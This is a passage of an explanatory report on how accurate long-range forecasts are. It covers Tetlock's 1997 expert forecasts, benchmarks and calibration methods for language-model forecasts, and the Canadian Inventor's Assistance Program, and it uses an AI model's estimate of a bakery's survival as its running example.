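Across all three periods, the nuclear experts averaged 0.034 and the non-experts 0.057. The experts' advantage came almost entirely from resolution, which was twice the non-experts' (0.046 against 0.023), while both groups had tiny calibration errors. At 25 years, the experts gave an average chance of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-experts.

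Experts forecast border changes no better than non-experts. The experts scored 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In forecasts 25 years ahead, the experts gave the changes that happened an average chance of 37%, and the non-experts 41%. Both groups gave 14% to the changes that didn't happen.

Errors also grew 2.5 times faster on borders, by about 0.005 a year compared with 0.002 for nuclear weapons. The base-rate rule's score worsens by the same 0.08 between 5 and 25 years in both subjects, so the extra time for borders to move doesn't explain the difference. What people knew about borders in 1997 seems to have become less useful sooner. Their errors on borders were about a third smaller than the base-rate rule's at five and ten years, but only about an eighth smaller at 25 years. The nuclear experts' errors at 25 years were still only half as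 large as the rule's.

In both subjects, the average of several people's forecasts beat the typical individual's forecast and the base-rate rule. The gain was largest at 25 years, where individual forecasts had the most random variation.

### How much weight these scores can bear

Tetlock and colleagues are frank about the weaknesses of the study, which was never a priority within the larger project. The samples were small, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round down to zero any chance that seemed closer to 0% than to 10%. As a result, 65% of the answers were zero.

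Because of those zeros, the average calibration error of about five percentage points mostly shows that events people called virtually impossible rarely happened. It is little help in judging whether events given a 35% chance happened 35% of the time, which is what a baker would want to know. The forecasts above 50% are more informative. On nuclear weapons, 51 of the experts' 66 such forecasts came true, but only 46 of the non-experts' 83. On borders, about three-quarters came true in both groups. Both groups also missed many events. Among the experts' forecasts about border changes that happened, 96 were below 50% and only 56 were above it.

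The data also include very few real events. Three countries account for every nuclear success, and Pakistan and North Korea count twice because the researchers asked about them in both years. Ethiopia, Russia and Serbia appear in seven of the nine border changes. The statistical tests treat each combination of country and period as a separate case (126 for nuclear weapons), so they probably make the results look more certain than they are.

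The researchers tested how much the results depended on luck by rescoring the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, the experts' advantage would have been slightly larger. If Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had broken away, experts and non-experts would still have been level on borders. A nuclear war would have made a bigger difference. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the non-experts put it at 13%. No such war happened, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, the same forecasts would have given the experts a worse score than the non-experts (0.85 against 0.73).

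### Newer forecasts

Tetlock's later research, the Good Judgment Project, has far more data but covers much shorter periods. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes questions set more than a month but less than a year ahead. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%, which excluded events that were very unlikely to happen. Open Philanthropy cites the project's own analysis of how often forecasters were on the right side of 50%. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate then as they were 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser calls this compatible with accuracy declining slowly over longer periods, but the data stop at about a year.

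The next-longest test began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament about threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes the results. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

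Some of the misses were large, with forecasters underestimating progress in one technology and overestimating it in another. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it happened in July 2025. The median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual price was $7.50. Telling forecasters to be generally more cautious, or bolder, wouldn't have fixed both errors.

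The organisers also hoped that short-term results would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the subject experts were more pessimistic about the long run, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither side's views much. But the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of risk by 2100. The next group of questions resolves in 2030 and should show whether people who forecast well over three years also do so over eight.

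Public forecasting websites hold few scored forecasts made more than about a year ahead, according to Rethink Priorities. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous writer niplav analysed two of these sites, Metaculus and PredictionBook. On both, forecasts on the same question became more accurate as its date approached. When niplav compared all forecasts regardless of question, shorter-range ones were more accurate on Metaculus but not on PredictionBook. Data from these sites are difficult to interpret because people choose which questions to ask, and forecasts on a ten-year question with an obvious answer can score better than forecasts on a close election next month.

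### Is long-range forecasting possible?

Tetlock and colleagues describe two camps. "Radical sceptics" think that forecasting politics or economics many years ahead is futile, because small accidents can change the course of history and nobody can observe them all. "Moderate meliorists" agree that accuracy usually falls with time, but they expect to find subjects in which it falls slowly. Tetlock himself has moved between these positions. In 2015, he and Dan Gardner saw no evidence that anyone could predict political or economic events ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". In the later conference interview, he said that some longer-term prediction is possible where the science base is very strong, as people argue it is for climate change.

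The nuclear forecasts support the meliorists and are hard to reconcile with the strictest form of scepticism. Experts who spent a minute on each country distinguished future nuclear powers from other countries 25 years ahead, and did so better than well-educated people outside the field. The border forecasts also support the meliorists a little. Expertise didn't improve those forecasts, but experts and non-experts both did better than a rule that used the true base rates, so the events weren't entirely unpredictable.

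Sceptics can reply that the researchers picked questions that gave forecasters a chance. The researchers chose only outcomes that changed in between 5% and 25% of cases over 25 years, and they acknowledge the complaint that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Anyone who followed the news in 1997 could have ruled out Sweden and Brazil as future nuclear powers. Meliorists answer that the experts kept their advantage when the researchers counted only the hard cases, including in a test limited to the three countries that went nuclear. But a test on three countries can't rule out luck or show how the same people would have done on questions someone else had chosen.

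The researchers propose that sceptics and meliorists commit to predictions in advance, so that neither side can explain away every result. In their example, the sceptics predict that expertise has no effect beyond five years, give or take 0.1 standard deviations, and the meliorists predict an effect of 0.2, give or take 0.15. The measured effect was 0.40 for nuclear weapons, far outside the sceptics' range. For borders it was about 0.08 in favour of the non-experts, which fits the sceptics' prediction better. The measured effects include the five-year forecasts, and the researchers wrote the example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the method but doesn't settle the argument. Still, the same people considered both subjects in the same year, and the different results suggest that "can people forecast 25 years ahead?" is too broad a question.

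The researchers' best guess is that the results differed because building a bomb takes years and depends on well-understood engineering, whereas nobody has an equally good theory of why borders move. They suggest that four questions might be enough to reproduce the experts' nuclear forecasts: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is under threat, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions or aid could make it stop.

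### How far a bakery resembles these cases

Most countries in these studies stayed as they were, so a forecaster could earn a good score by giving low chances to nearly every change. That approach wouldn't work for new food businesses, because about half of them close within five years. An adviser who gave each one the correct base rate would have a Brier score of about 0.25, far worse than the 0.06 that forecasters scored on questions about borders over the same period. This difference comes from the events, not the adviser's skill. Good scores on slow-moving politics therefore don't show that anyone can tell which bakeries are likely to succeed.

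The forecasters also had much more information than anyone has about the bakery, which doesn't exist yet. North Korea had a long public history and a weapons programme under way when the experts considered it. The baker can change her plans after hearing the forecast, which no country did in response to an anonymous questionnaire. The main questions in *Expert Political Judgment*, about elections and economic growth over a few years, are probably closer to her case, and the experts did poorly on them. Studies that followed inventors after advisers had told them their chances are closer still.

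The bakery is easier to forecast in one respect, because anyone can look up how many food businesses survive for five years. Forecasters in 1997 had no such figure for how often countries like these acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years. Simple rules based on past figures beat the experts in *Expert Political Judgment* and individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament. An assistant that moves far from the published rate because of a few details in the user's message is therefore trying to do what human experts have mostly failed to do. The user should ask which details changed the figure and how strongly each is known to affect survival.

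## How well AI systems' probabilities match outcomes

Researchers have scored language models on thousands of real events, but nearly always on questions that resolved within days or months. No one appears to have scored forecasts that models made several years ahead. ChatGPT can't have a five-year record until late 2027, because OpenAI released it in November 2022. Anyone judging the assistant's 35% for the bakery has to rely on much shorter forecasts and on methods that don't require waiting years for outcomes.

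### Scores on events that have resolved

Prophet Arena tests AI forecasts on events from prediction markets, adding 20 new events a day. Traders in these markets buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price implies a probability. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. The models were recent and the events were live, so the forecasts must have looked months ahead at most. Many models had small calibration errors. Their weaknesses included recalling past events incorrectly, misreading sources and taking in new information more slowly than traders did as the resolution date approached.

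Prophet Arena gives every model the current market prices along with a set of news results. A model that copied those prices would be about as well calibrated as the traders. Nobody trades contracts on whether one user's bakery will earn her as much as her old salary, so the assistant has no market price to use.

According to Yang and colleagues, the live test FutureX doesn't ask for probabilities, so it can't measure calibration, while another live test, ForecastBench, collects probabilities at several time horizons. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, cite a ForecastBench paper from 2024, now two years old, for the finding that leading models struggled to outperform skilled human forecasters.

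In Dai and colleagues' own, more recent comparison, people also forecast better than AI. The comparison used 1,614 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a Brier score of 0.146, worse than the human crowd's 0.061. The model gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% on 80% of the questions, and the crowd did so on 92%.

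The real gap is probably smaller. The Polymarket crowd's forecast appears to be an average of each market's prices from opening to close, so it includes prices from the last days, when the answer may have been nearly certain. The models seem to have worked from the text of the question alone. Newer models may also do better than Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from 2025.

Much of the crowd's advantage was in resolution. In pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, the crowd had given the higher chance to the event that happened 96% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 50% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 was also overconfident, which made its Brier score considerably worse. Dai and colleagues trained a far smaller model, with one billion parameters, to forecast from the question alone. It got only 65% of the pairs right, but its Brier score of 0.140 was slightly better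 than Claude Sonnet 4's.

Accuracy also varies widely by subject. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models without web access 25 questions in each of six subjects, all from January to July 2025. The models chose the right side on 84–88% of the geopolitics questions but on only 40–56% of the finance questions, which is about as well as chance. Twenty-five questions per subject is a small sample, and all four models answered the same ones, but the results still show that a good overall score doesn't guarantee a good score on finance questions.

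The Brier scores in that study call for more caution. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitics questions, yet its Brier score was 0.40, which would be impossible if its numbers were all the chance of "yes". A forecast on the right side of 50% scores at most 0.25 and one on the wrong side at most 1, so the worst possible average is 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The prompt asked for a yes or a no and then for a "confidence". GPT-4.1 probably sometimes gave its confidence in a "no", which the scoring counted as the chance of a "yes". A user could likewise misread an assistant's "probably not, 85%" as an 85% chance of "yes".

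Karkar and Chopra then added up to ten news snippets to each question. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.26 to 0.23 in finance but worsened from 0.24 to 0.27 in entertainment. One question asked whether applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. A model correctly answered yes, but after reading the news it mistook MATS for the Mid-America Trucking Show and switched to no. On another question, a model switched from a correct no to a wrong yes after reading headlines that higher tariffs on China were likely. Searching the web first therefore doesn't necessarily make an assistant's figure better.

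### How a model arrives at a percentage

A language model writes its reply one small piece of text at a time, choosing each piece based on all the text before it. The "35" in the assistant's answer is one of those pieces. Unless the model looks up a rate or runs a calculation, it produces that number without counting any bakeries. The text before the number can change it, so researchers often make the model reason first. Karkar and Chopra prompt the model to restate the question, list and rate the reasons for "no" and for "yes", weigh them, and give an initial probability. It must then consider whether that figure is too confident or not confident enough before giving a final one.

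Asking the same question several times and averaging the answers removes some of the random variation. If the assistant gives the bakery 30%, 35% and 46% in three separate conversations, the average is 37%. In Dai and colleagues' tests, averaging ten answers from Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lowered its Brier score from 0.158 to 0.143. Averaging three answers from Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its score only from 0.146 to 0.143.

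Averaging repeated answers can't remove an error they all share. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models trivia questions, then asked each question three more times. The models gave 17 wrong answers between them, and in six of those cases all three later answers repeated the mistake.

### Weighing each piece of evidence separately

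*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does the final calculation outside the language model. After a search gathers the evidence, the method sets a starting probability from historical data where a reliable record exists. Otherwise, it usually uses an estimate the model makes from background knowledge before seeing any of the evidence.

The model then reads each piece of evidence on its own, without seeing the other pieces or a running total, and labels how strongly it supports or opposes each possible answer. It also notes where the evidence came from, so that the program can keep only one of several articles that repeat the same report. The program can request each reading more than once and give less weight to evidence on which the readings disagree. Finally, a fixed formula converts the labels into numbers and combines them with the starting probability. For a yes-or-no question, the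 simplest version is:

Final odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence

A likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the outcome will happen than if it won't. Suppose the assistant starts with a 55% chance that the bakery will last five years, which is odds of 55 to 45, or 1.22. Under the method, the baker's supply contract with two hotels has a ratio of 1.5, and a supermarket's plan to open across the road has a ratio of 0.5. The final odds are 1.22 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.92, or a 48% chance.

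Because the formula is fixed, the user can remove one item and recalculate. Without the supermarket the chance would be 65%, so the supermarket lowers it by 17 points. If the program had counted two newspaper reports about the same supermarket as separate evidence, the chance would have fallen to 31%. These ratios are invented. A real assistant would have a similar problem, because it would turn a label such as "moderate support" into a number that nobody has measured for bakeries.

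Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with the usual method, in which a model reads all the evidence at once and gives a forecast. On the set of tasks they analysed most closely, LEAP lowered the Brier score from 0.269 to 0.206 and the calibration error from 0.184 to 0.088. Halving or doubling the strength of all the evidence made little difference to LEAP's Brier score (0.217 and 0.214), but removing the starting probability raised it to 0.281, worse than the usual method's. Giving the usual method the same starting probability lowered its score only to 0.251. Base rates therefore seem to matter for models as they do for human forecasters.

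LEAP improved the Brier score for three of the five models that Chen and colleagues tested and made it very slightly worse for the other two. The full benchmark mixes forecasts with research questions whose answers already existed, so it isn't purely a test of prediction.

LEAP reduced overconfidence by 13 percentage points at seven days and by 23 points at 60 days, the longest horizon tested. Its advantage grew because the usual method's forecasts stayed confident as the evidence became more indirect. It would be useful if that trend continued, but 60 days is about a thirtieth of the bakery's five years, and Chen and colleagues leave longer horizons to future work.

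*CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method that also removes duplicate evidence and gives less weight to old evidence only indirectly linked to the outcome. Its baseline results show how much the wording of a request can matter. Averaged over four sets of questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small older model, had a Brier score of 0.269 when it answered directly and 0.246 when it reasoned step by step. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

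### Correcting the number with past results

A simpler remedy is to adjust a model's percentages to match what happened after its earlier forecasts, just as a client could read the overconfident adviser's 90% as 60%. Platt scaling does this with a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, while isotonic regression uses a stepped curve that never falls. Both methods keep the forecasts in essentially the same order, so they improve calibration but can't help the model tell stronger plans from weaker ones.

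Developers can also train a model to forecast by rewarding it for good Brier scores. This works because the Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true chance. If the bakery's true chance is 35%, an assistant that states 35% has an expected score of 0.35 × 0.65² + 0.65 × 0.35² = 0.23. If it states 60%, its expected score is worse, at 0.35 × 0.4² + 0.65 × 0.6² = 0.29. OpenForecaster-8B is a version of the small model Qwen3-8B trained with rewards for both accuracy and a good Brier score.

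Dai and colleagues' own method, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, also estimates how uncertain a forecast is. A small language model reads the question and the larger model's percentage, and produces a distribution over the possible chances instead of a single corrected figure. In its simplest version this is a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β:

Chance of the event = α / (α + β)

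Variance of that chance = αβ / [(α + β)² (α + β + 1)]

A beta curve with α = 3 and β = 2 gives a 60% chance, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With α = 30 and β = 20, the chance is still 60%, but the standard deviation is only 7 points. Outcomes alone can't show which curve the calibrator should use, because each event has only one outcome and both curves give it a 60% chance of happening.

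Human forecasts supply the missing information. The calibrator learns to produce a narrow curve when the forecasters on Metaculus mostly agree and a wide one when they disagree. For Polymarket, Dai and colleagues instead use the spread of prices over the life of the market. Training penalises the calibrator both for giving a low chance to what happened and for producing a curve unlike the crowd's. The full version combines five Beta curves so it can represent a crowd split into opposing camps.

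The table compares these methods on Dai and colleagues' 1,614 questions.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4: Brier score | Claude Sonnet 4: calibration error | Qwen3-8B: Brier score | Qwen3-8B: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.185 | 0.164 |
| Average of repeated answers (3 for Claude, 10 for Qwen) | 0.143 | 0.100 | 0.169 | 0.148 |
| Training on a scoring rule (OpenForecaster-8B) | not tested | not tested | 0.157 | 0.084 |
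| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.151 | 0.094 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.038 | 0.141 | 0.054 |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.137 | 0.050 |
| Human crowd | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.061 | 0.055 |

The simple corrections produce most of the improvement. After correction, Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error is lower than the crowd's, but its Brier score is still twice the crowd's. Correction brought the model's percentages closer to how often the events happened, but it didn't give the model the information that the forecasters and traders had.

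A correction can also fail on new kinds of questions. Dai and colleagues applied the corrections they learned from Metaculus and Polymarket to questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. For Qwen3-32B, Platt scaling raised the calibration error from 0.097 to 0.148, and isotonic regression raised it to 0.141. The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator lowered it to 0.059, but the Brier score was still 0.228, not much better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

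To correct an assistant's five-year forecast for the bakery, a developer would need hundreds of five-year forecasts for small shops whose outcomes are already known. Without them, the developer would have to use a correction based on short-term questions about public events, and the Kalshi results suggest that this could make the estimate less accurate.

### What a model's stated confidence tracks

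A baker who doubts the 35% may ask the assistant how sure it is. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives a reason to be wary of the reply. Eight models answered quiz questions and rated their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". If stated confidence mainly reflected the chance that an answer was right, it should predict correctness about as well as it predicts this choice.

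The model's confidence predicted whether it would stand by an answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran compared pairs of answers, as in the pairs of events above, and checked how often the model was more confident in the right answer and how often it was more confident in the answer it stood by. The second percentage was 16 points higher on average.

Part of this gap would arise automatically if a model withdrew every answer whose confidence fell below some level. Its confidence would then predict its choices very well, even if that confidence were only a rough estimate of being right. To test this explanation, Kumaran used the probabilities that models assign internally to each answer. In the four models that answered without extended reasoning, these probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. After Kumaran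 removed the part of stated confidence that the internal probabilities could explain, the remainder still predicted the model's choice in 64% of pairs, but it predicted correctness in only 49%, no better than guessing.

Measurements inside Google's Gemma 4 support the same conclusion. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity just after it answered could predict its later choice in 94% of pairs, but correctness in only 66%. The model hadn't yet seen the instruction to choose. When Kumaran shifted the activity associated with stated confidence, the model's choices shifted too.

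Meyer and colleagues found stated confidence far more useful. In their trivia test, when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence in 96% of pairs for one model and 94% for the other. But those models got more than 90% of the questions right, so the result rests on only 17 wrong answers. The models without extended reasoning in Kumaran's study got between 29% and 65% right. Confidence may be a good guide to occasional mistakes on easy questions but a poor guide on hard questions, although nobody has tested that explanation directly.

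Errors in the answer key may also affect the results, because a correct answer marked wrong makes justified confidence look like overconfidence. When Meyer and colleagues checked the apparent mistakes by hand, they found that seven were correct answers. Asking for confidence in different but equivalent words also moved the figure by 4 to 8 points on average.

Neither study asked for forecasts, where even a perfect model would often have to give a chance well below 100%. The closest evidence comes from Dai and colleagues, who asked models how confident they were in their predictions of real events. Higher stated confidence generally didn't go with smaller errors. Disagreement between repeated answers was a better indicator of likely error, and the width of the calibrator's curve was better still. This fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence is a poor measure of accuracy, but it doesn't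 show that confidence in a forecast reflects a readiness to commit. A baker would probably learn more from how much the figure varies across several new conversations than from asking the assistant how sure it is.

### Substitutes for waiting

Researchers can avoid waiting several years for results by testing predictions on older companies whose outcomes are already known. *LLM-AR* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) did this with 6,000 founders of US start-ups. A language model wrote rules about which traits lead to success, and a separate program applied them. Of the founders the system picked as likely to succeed, 59.5% had succeeded, compared with 10% of the whole sample. But it picked only 8.7% of the successful founders.

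Only about 1.9% of such start-ups succeed by the study's definition, so successes were about five times too common in the sample. Among 10,000 start-ups at the real rate, 190 would succeed. If the system kept the same rates of hits and false alarms, it would pick about 17 of those successes and 65 of the failures, so about 20% of its picks would succeed, instead of 59.5%. Even 20% may be too high. Successful companies in the sample had sold for, listed at or raised more than $500 million, while unsuccessful ones had raised between $100,000 and $4 million. The sample left out the companies in between, which are probably the hardest to classify.

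A model may also have learned how a company turned out from later news in its training text. To try to prevent this, LLM-AR used only information from before each company's founding and turned the profiles into numerical scores without names.

Sadia and Cheng (2025), in *CrunchLLM*, claim more than 80% accuracy in predicting which companies would go public or be bought. They trained their models on equal numbers of successes and failures, which is far from the real mix. Their data also came from a June 2025 snapshot of a business database and included the total money raised, the number of funding rounds and the number of executives. Some of that money and those executives may have arrived because the company was already succeeding. An adviser who meets the baker before she opens has no such information. Both studies' definitions of success would also count a bakery as a failure even if it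 paid its owner well for 30 years.

Another substitute is to test models on long series of numbers, such as daily sales. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models built to continue any series. These models give, for example, a value that the true figure should stay below 90% of the time. Their stated percentages were mostly within about five points of the actual ones, and on three of the six datasets this held even 64 steps ahead. But each of those steps was an hour or a day, so 64 steps cover nine weeks at most. On the only monthly data, which covered patents, every method made large errors and was overconfident.

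The study also shows one way long forecasts become overconfident. Some models predict a short block of values, add those predictions to the data as though they had happened, and then predict the next block. Each new block therefore leaves out the uncertainty in the earlier predictions. All the models that worked this way were overconfident in their long-range forecasts, especially when the blocks were short. An adviser makes a similar mistake by assuming that the bakery's first year will go as predicted and then forecasting the fifth year on that basis. These tests also need a long record of past values to extend, which a bakery that hasn't opened doesn't have.

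Researchers can also check, before any outcomes are known, whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. At least one of those figures must be too high. But consistency is little evidence of accuracy, since a model that gave each party 50% in every election would be consistent without helping anyone predict the winner.

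Researchers can simulate the years instead of waiting for them, as in the study of AI financial advice that MIT Sloan announced. A computer can run thousands of simulated lives quickly, so there is no long wait or shortage of cases. But the results can only be as realistic as the assumptions about incomes and investment returns, and the assumption that people follow the model's advice. To test the bakery forecast this way, someone would first have to set a success rate for each kind of shop, and an assistant whose forecasts matched those rates would score well even if the rates were wrong.

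## Field studies of people who were told their chances

In 1976 the Inventor's Assistance Program in Waterloo, Ontario, began giving Canadian inventors an outside judgment of whether their projects would succeed, a service similar to what users want from an AI adviser. Researchers later telephoned the inventors to ask what had happened. Their findings show how well experts judged ordinary people's plans and what those people did with the advice.

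### How the programme judged an idea

Cummer, who headed the centre that ran the programme, describes it in *Commercializing Inventions* (1998). By then the programme had assessed almost 12,000 ideas, many of them household products from people who invented in their spare time. The fee had risen from 50 to 345 Canadian dollars, which was still less than half the cost of an assessment. A government grant paid the rest.

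*Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) describes the review procedure. The inventor filled in a questionnaire and could add sketches, test reports or patent applications. An analyst, typically an engineer, searched databases and took a few similar ideas from a library of past reviews. The analyst then rated the idea A (very good), B (moderate) or C (a critical flaw) on each of 37 "cues", such as whether it worked better than the alternatives, how much the tooling would cost and whether a patent could protect it.

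The analyst used judgment, not a formula, to combine the 37 ratings into an overall forecast from A to E. An idea with a critical flaw usually got a D or an E. Colleagues discussed the rating before agreeing on a final one. The process took five to seven hours. Analysts avoided talking to the inventor because they saw impartiality as the main thing they had to offer.

Clients received their scores and a recommendation, but no percentage. Until 1997, the analysts had no figures on how many past ideas had reached the market, although the senior analyst's guess of "less than 10%" was close.

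### How well the ratings matched the results

Åstebro and Koehler obtained results for 559 ideas from 1989 to 1993 and another 465 from 1994 to 2001. They counted an idea as a success if the inventor had ever started to sell it or a later version of it. In the first group 11% succeeded, and in the second 9%.

| Rating | Recommendation | Ideas, 1989–1993 | Reached the market | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Reached the market |
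|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Develop it | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B | May go ahead, but collect more data | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C | Go ahead, but expect modest returns | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D | Doubtful, further development not recommended | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E | Stop | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |

In the first period, the success rate rose with each step up in rating. The published rates imply that if an idea that reached the market is paired at random with one that didn't, the successful idea has the better rating about 81% of the time, counting ties as half. The analysts encouraged 45 of the 60 successes by giving them a C or better. They also encouraged 103 ideas that never sold, so most of the ideas they encouraged failed.

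The analysts did well by the standards of their field. Åstebro and Koehler cite an experiment in which 51 venture capitalists judged early-stage projects and were right between 17% and 40% of the time, while a simple statistical model was right 60% of the time. The inventors' analysts roughly matched the statistical models that Åstebro and Koehler built. One model used only four of the cues (expected profit, development risk, performance against alternatives, and legal protection) and classified 80.5% of the ideas correctly, compared with the analysts' 78.9%, so most of the other cues probably added little.

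After 1993, 81% of the analysts' forecasts were right, and Åstebro and Koehler conclude from this that the forecasts stayed accurate. But an adviser who predicted failure for every idea in that period would have been right 91% of the time. The analysts gave most ideas a D, and only 14 of the 40 successes received a better grade. The figure for pairs drops from 81% to about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The analysts could still tell good ideas from bad ones somewhat better than chance, but much less well than the 81% accuracy suggests.

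The meaning of a rating could also change. Cummer reports that only 25% of A-rated ideas from 1977 to 1993 reached the market, compared with 71% in the table. Both figures seem to come from the same telephone survey, yet the longer period contains fewer A ratings than the shorter one, so an A must mean something different in each count. An inventor told that her idea had earned an A, the top rating, couldn't have worked out her chances without knowing which definition applied.

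### Why the forecasts were too high

Because the analysts gave no percentages, Åstebro and Koehler inferred them with a statistical model that used the cues to predict whether the analysts would encourage an idea. The model matched 90% of the analysts' decisions. It also produced a probability for each idea, which Åstebro and Koehler treated as the analysts' forecast. These forecasts were too high overall, and they differed more between strong and weak ideas than the results justified.

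Åstebro and Koehler attribute this to the analysts concentrating on the idea in front of them and giving too little weight to how often ideas in general reach the market. Suppose that an impressive feature is four times as common among ideas that reach the market as among ideas that don't. If the base rate is 11%, an idea with that feature has about a 33% chance of success. An analyst who thinks only about the feature is in effect starting from 50%, and will arrive at 80%.

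The same habit exaggerates the differences between ideas. If the feature is only twice as common among successes, the chance should rise to 20%, but the product looks equally impressive to an analyst who doesn't know how weakly such features predict sales. The analysts could have corrected both errors with the library of past reviews, but they used it to find a few similar products, not to count how many had sold.

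To test this explanation, Åstebro and Koehler separated the 201 ideas with the most uncertain demand or development from the other 358. About 4% of the uncertain ideas reached the market, compared with 15% of the rest. The inferred forecasts were lower for the uncertain ideas, but not by enough to match this difference.

However, the evidence on calibration is weaker than that on ranking, because the model actually estimated the chance that an idea would be encouraged. The analysts encouraged 26% of the ideas and only 11% succeeded, so the inferred forecasts were bound to be too high on average. An analyst could reasonably give a C to an idea with a 20% chance of modest sales. If asked for percentages, the analysts might have given more cautious answers than the model's.

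As a simple remedy, Åstebro and Koehler suggest looking up how often ideas with the same rating succeeded in the past. An inventor with a C would hear 20%, whatever the analyst's impression. For the 1989–1993 ideas, this method gives a Brier score of 0.071, better than the 0.096 for telling everyone 11%. But that test uses the same ideas that supplied the rates. If the centre had applied those rates to the 1994–2001 ideas, the score would have been 0.080, no better than the 0.079 for telling everyone 11%.

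### What inventors did after the advice to stop

About three-quarters of the clients received a D or an E, meaning the centre advised them to stop. *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) reports that 29% of inventors who received this advice kept spending money on the project and 51% kept spending time, so at least 22% continued to spend time but no money. Cummer's figures show that 49% of clients with a D and 59% of those with an E followed the advice, so the more strongly worded recommendation had only slightly more effect.

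Still, when the survey asked inventors why their ideas hadn't reached the market, 44% said one reason was that they had followed the centre's recommendation, and 28% mentioned a lack of capital. The ratings themselves may therefore have caused some of the low success rate among ideas rated D or E. But Åstebro and Koehler cite a separate analysis which found that the quality of the idea explained most of the inventors' later effort and the advice had only a small effect of its own.

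The perseverance study compared 820 inventors with 300 other Canadians, according to *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2014). It measured optimism as a general expectation that good things will happen, and overconfidence by asking people to predict their scores on a general knowledge test. The inventors were higher on both, but only optimism was linked to persistence. After being advised to quit, optimists spent 166% more than pessimists.

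Inventors who had already spent more on a project also tended to spend more after being told to stop. Those who had put in $10,000 typically put in another $10,000. This looks like the sunk-cost bias, in which people continue because of money they can't get back. But continuing could also be partly sensible, since an inventor who has paid for a working prototype may have less left to pay for. Wealthier inventors can also afford to spend more at every stage. *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?* (Adomdza) found that the longer people had worked on an invention, the more likely they were to discount the advice. An exaggerated sense of control over the outcome also affected whether they discounted it.

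Many business owners seem to think the odds for similar businesses don't apply to them. Åstebro and colleagues cite a survey of 3,000 entrepreneurs in which 33% rated their own chance of success at ten out of ten while giving much lower odds to businesses like theirs. A baker who thinks this way could accept that 45% of food businesses close within five years and still ignore that figure when judging her own chances.

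### Whether persisting was a mistake

The ratings table understates the chances of inventors who kept going, because it includes people who gave up. In Cummer's figures, 27 of the 657 D-rated ideas reached the market. If all 27 came from the 51% of inventors who ignored the advice, the success rate among those inventors was about 8%. For E-rated ideas, the same calculation gives 4% to 5%.

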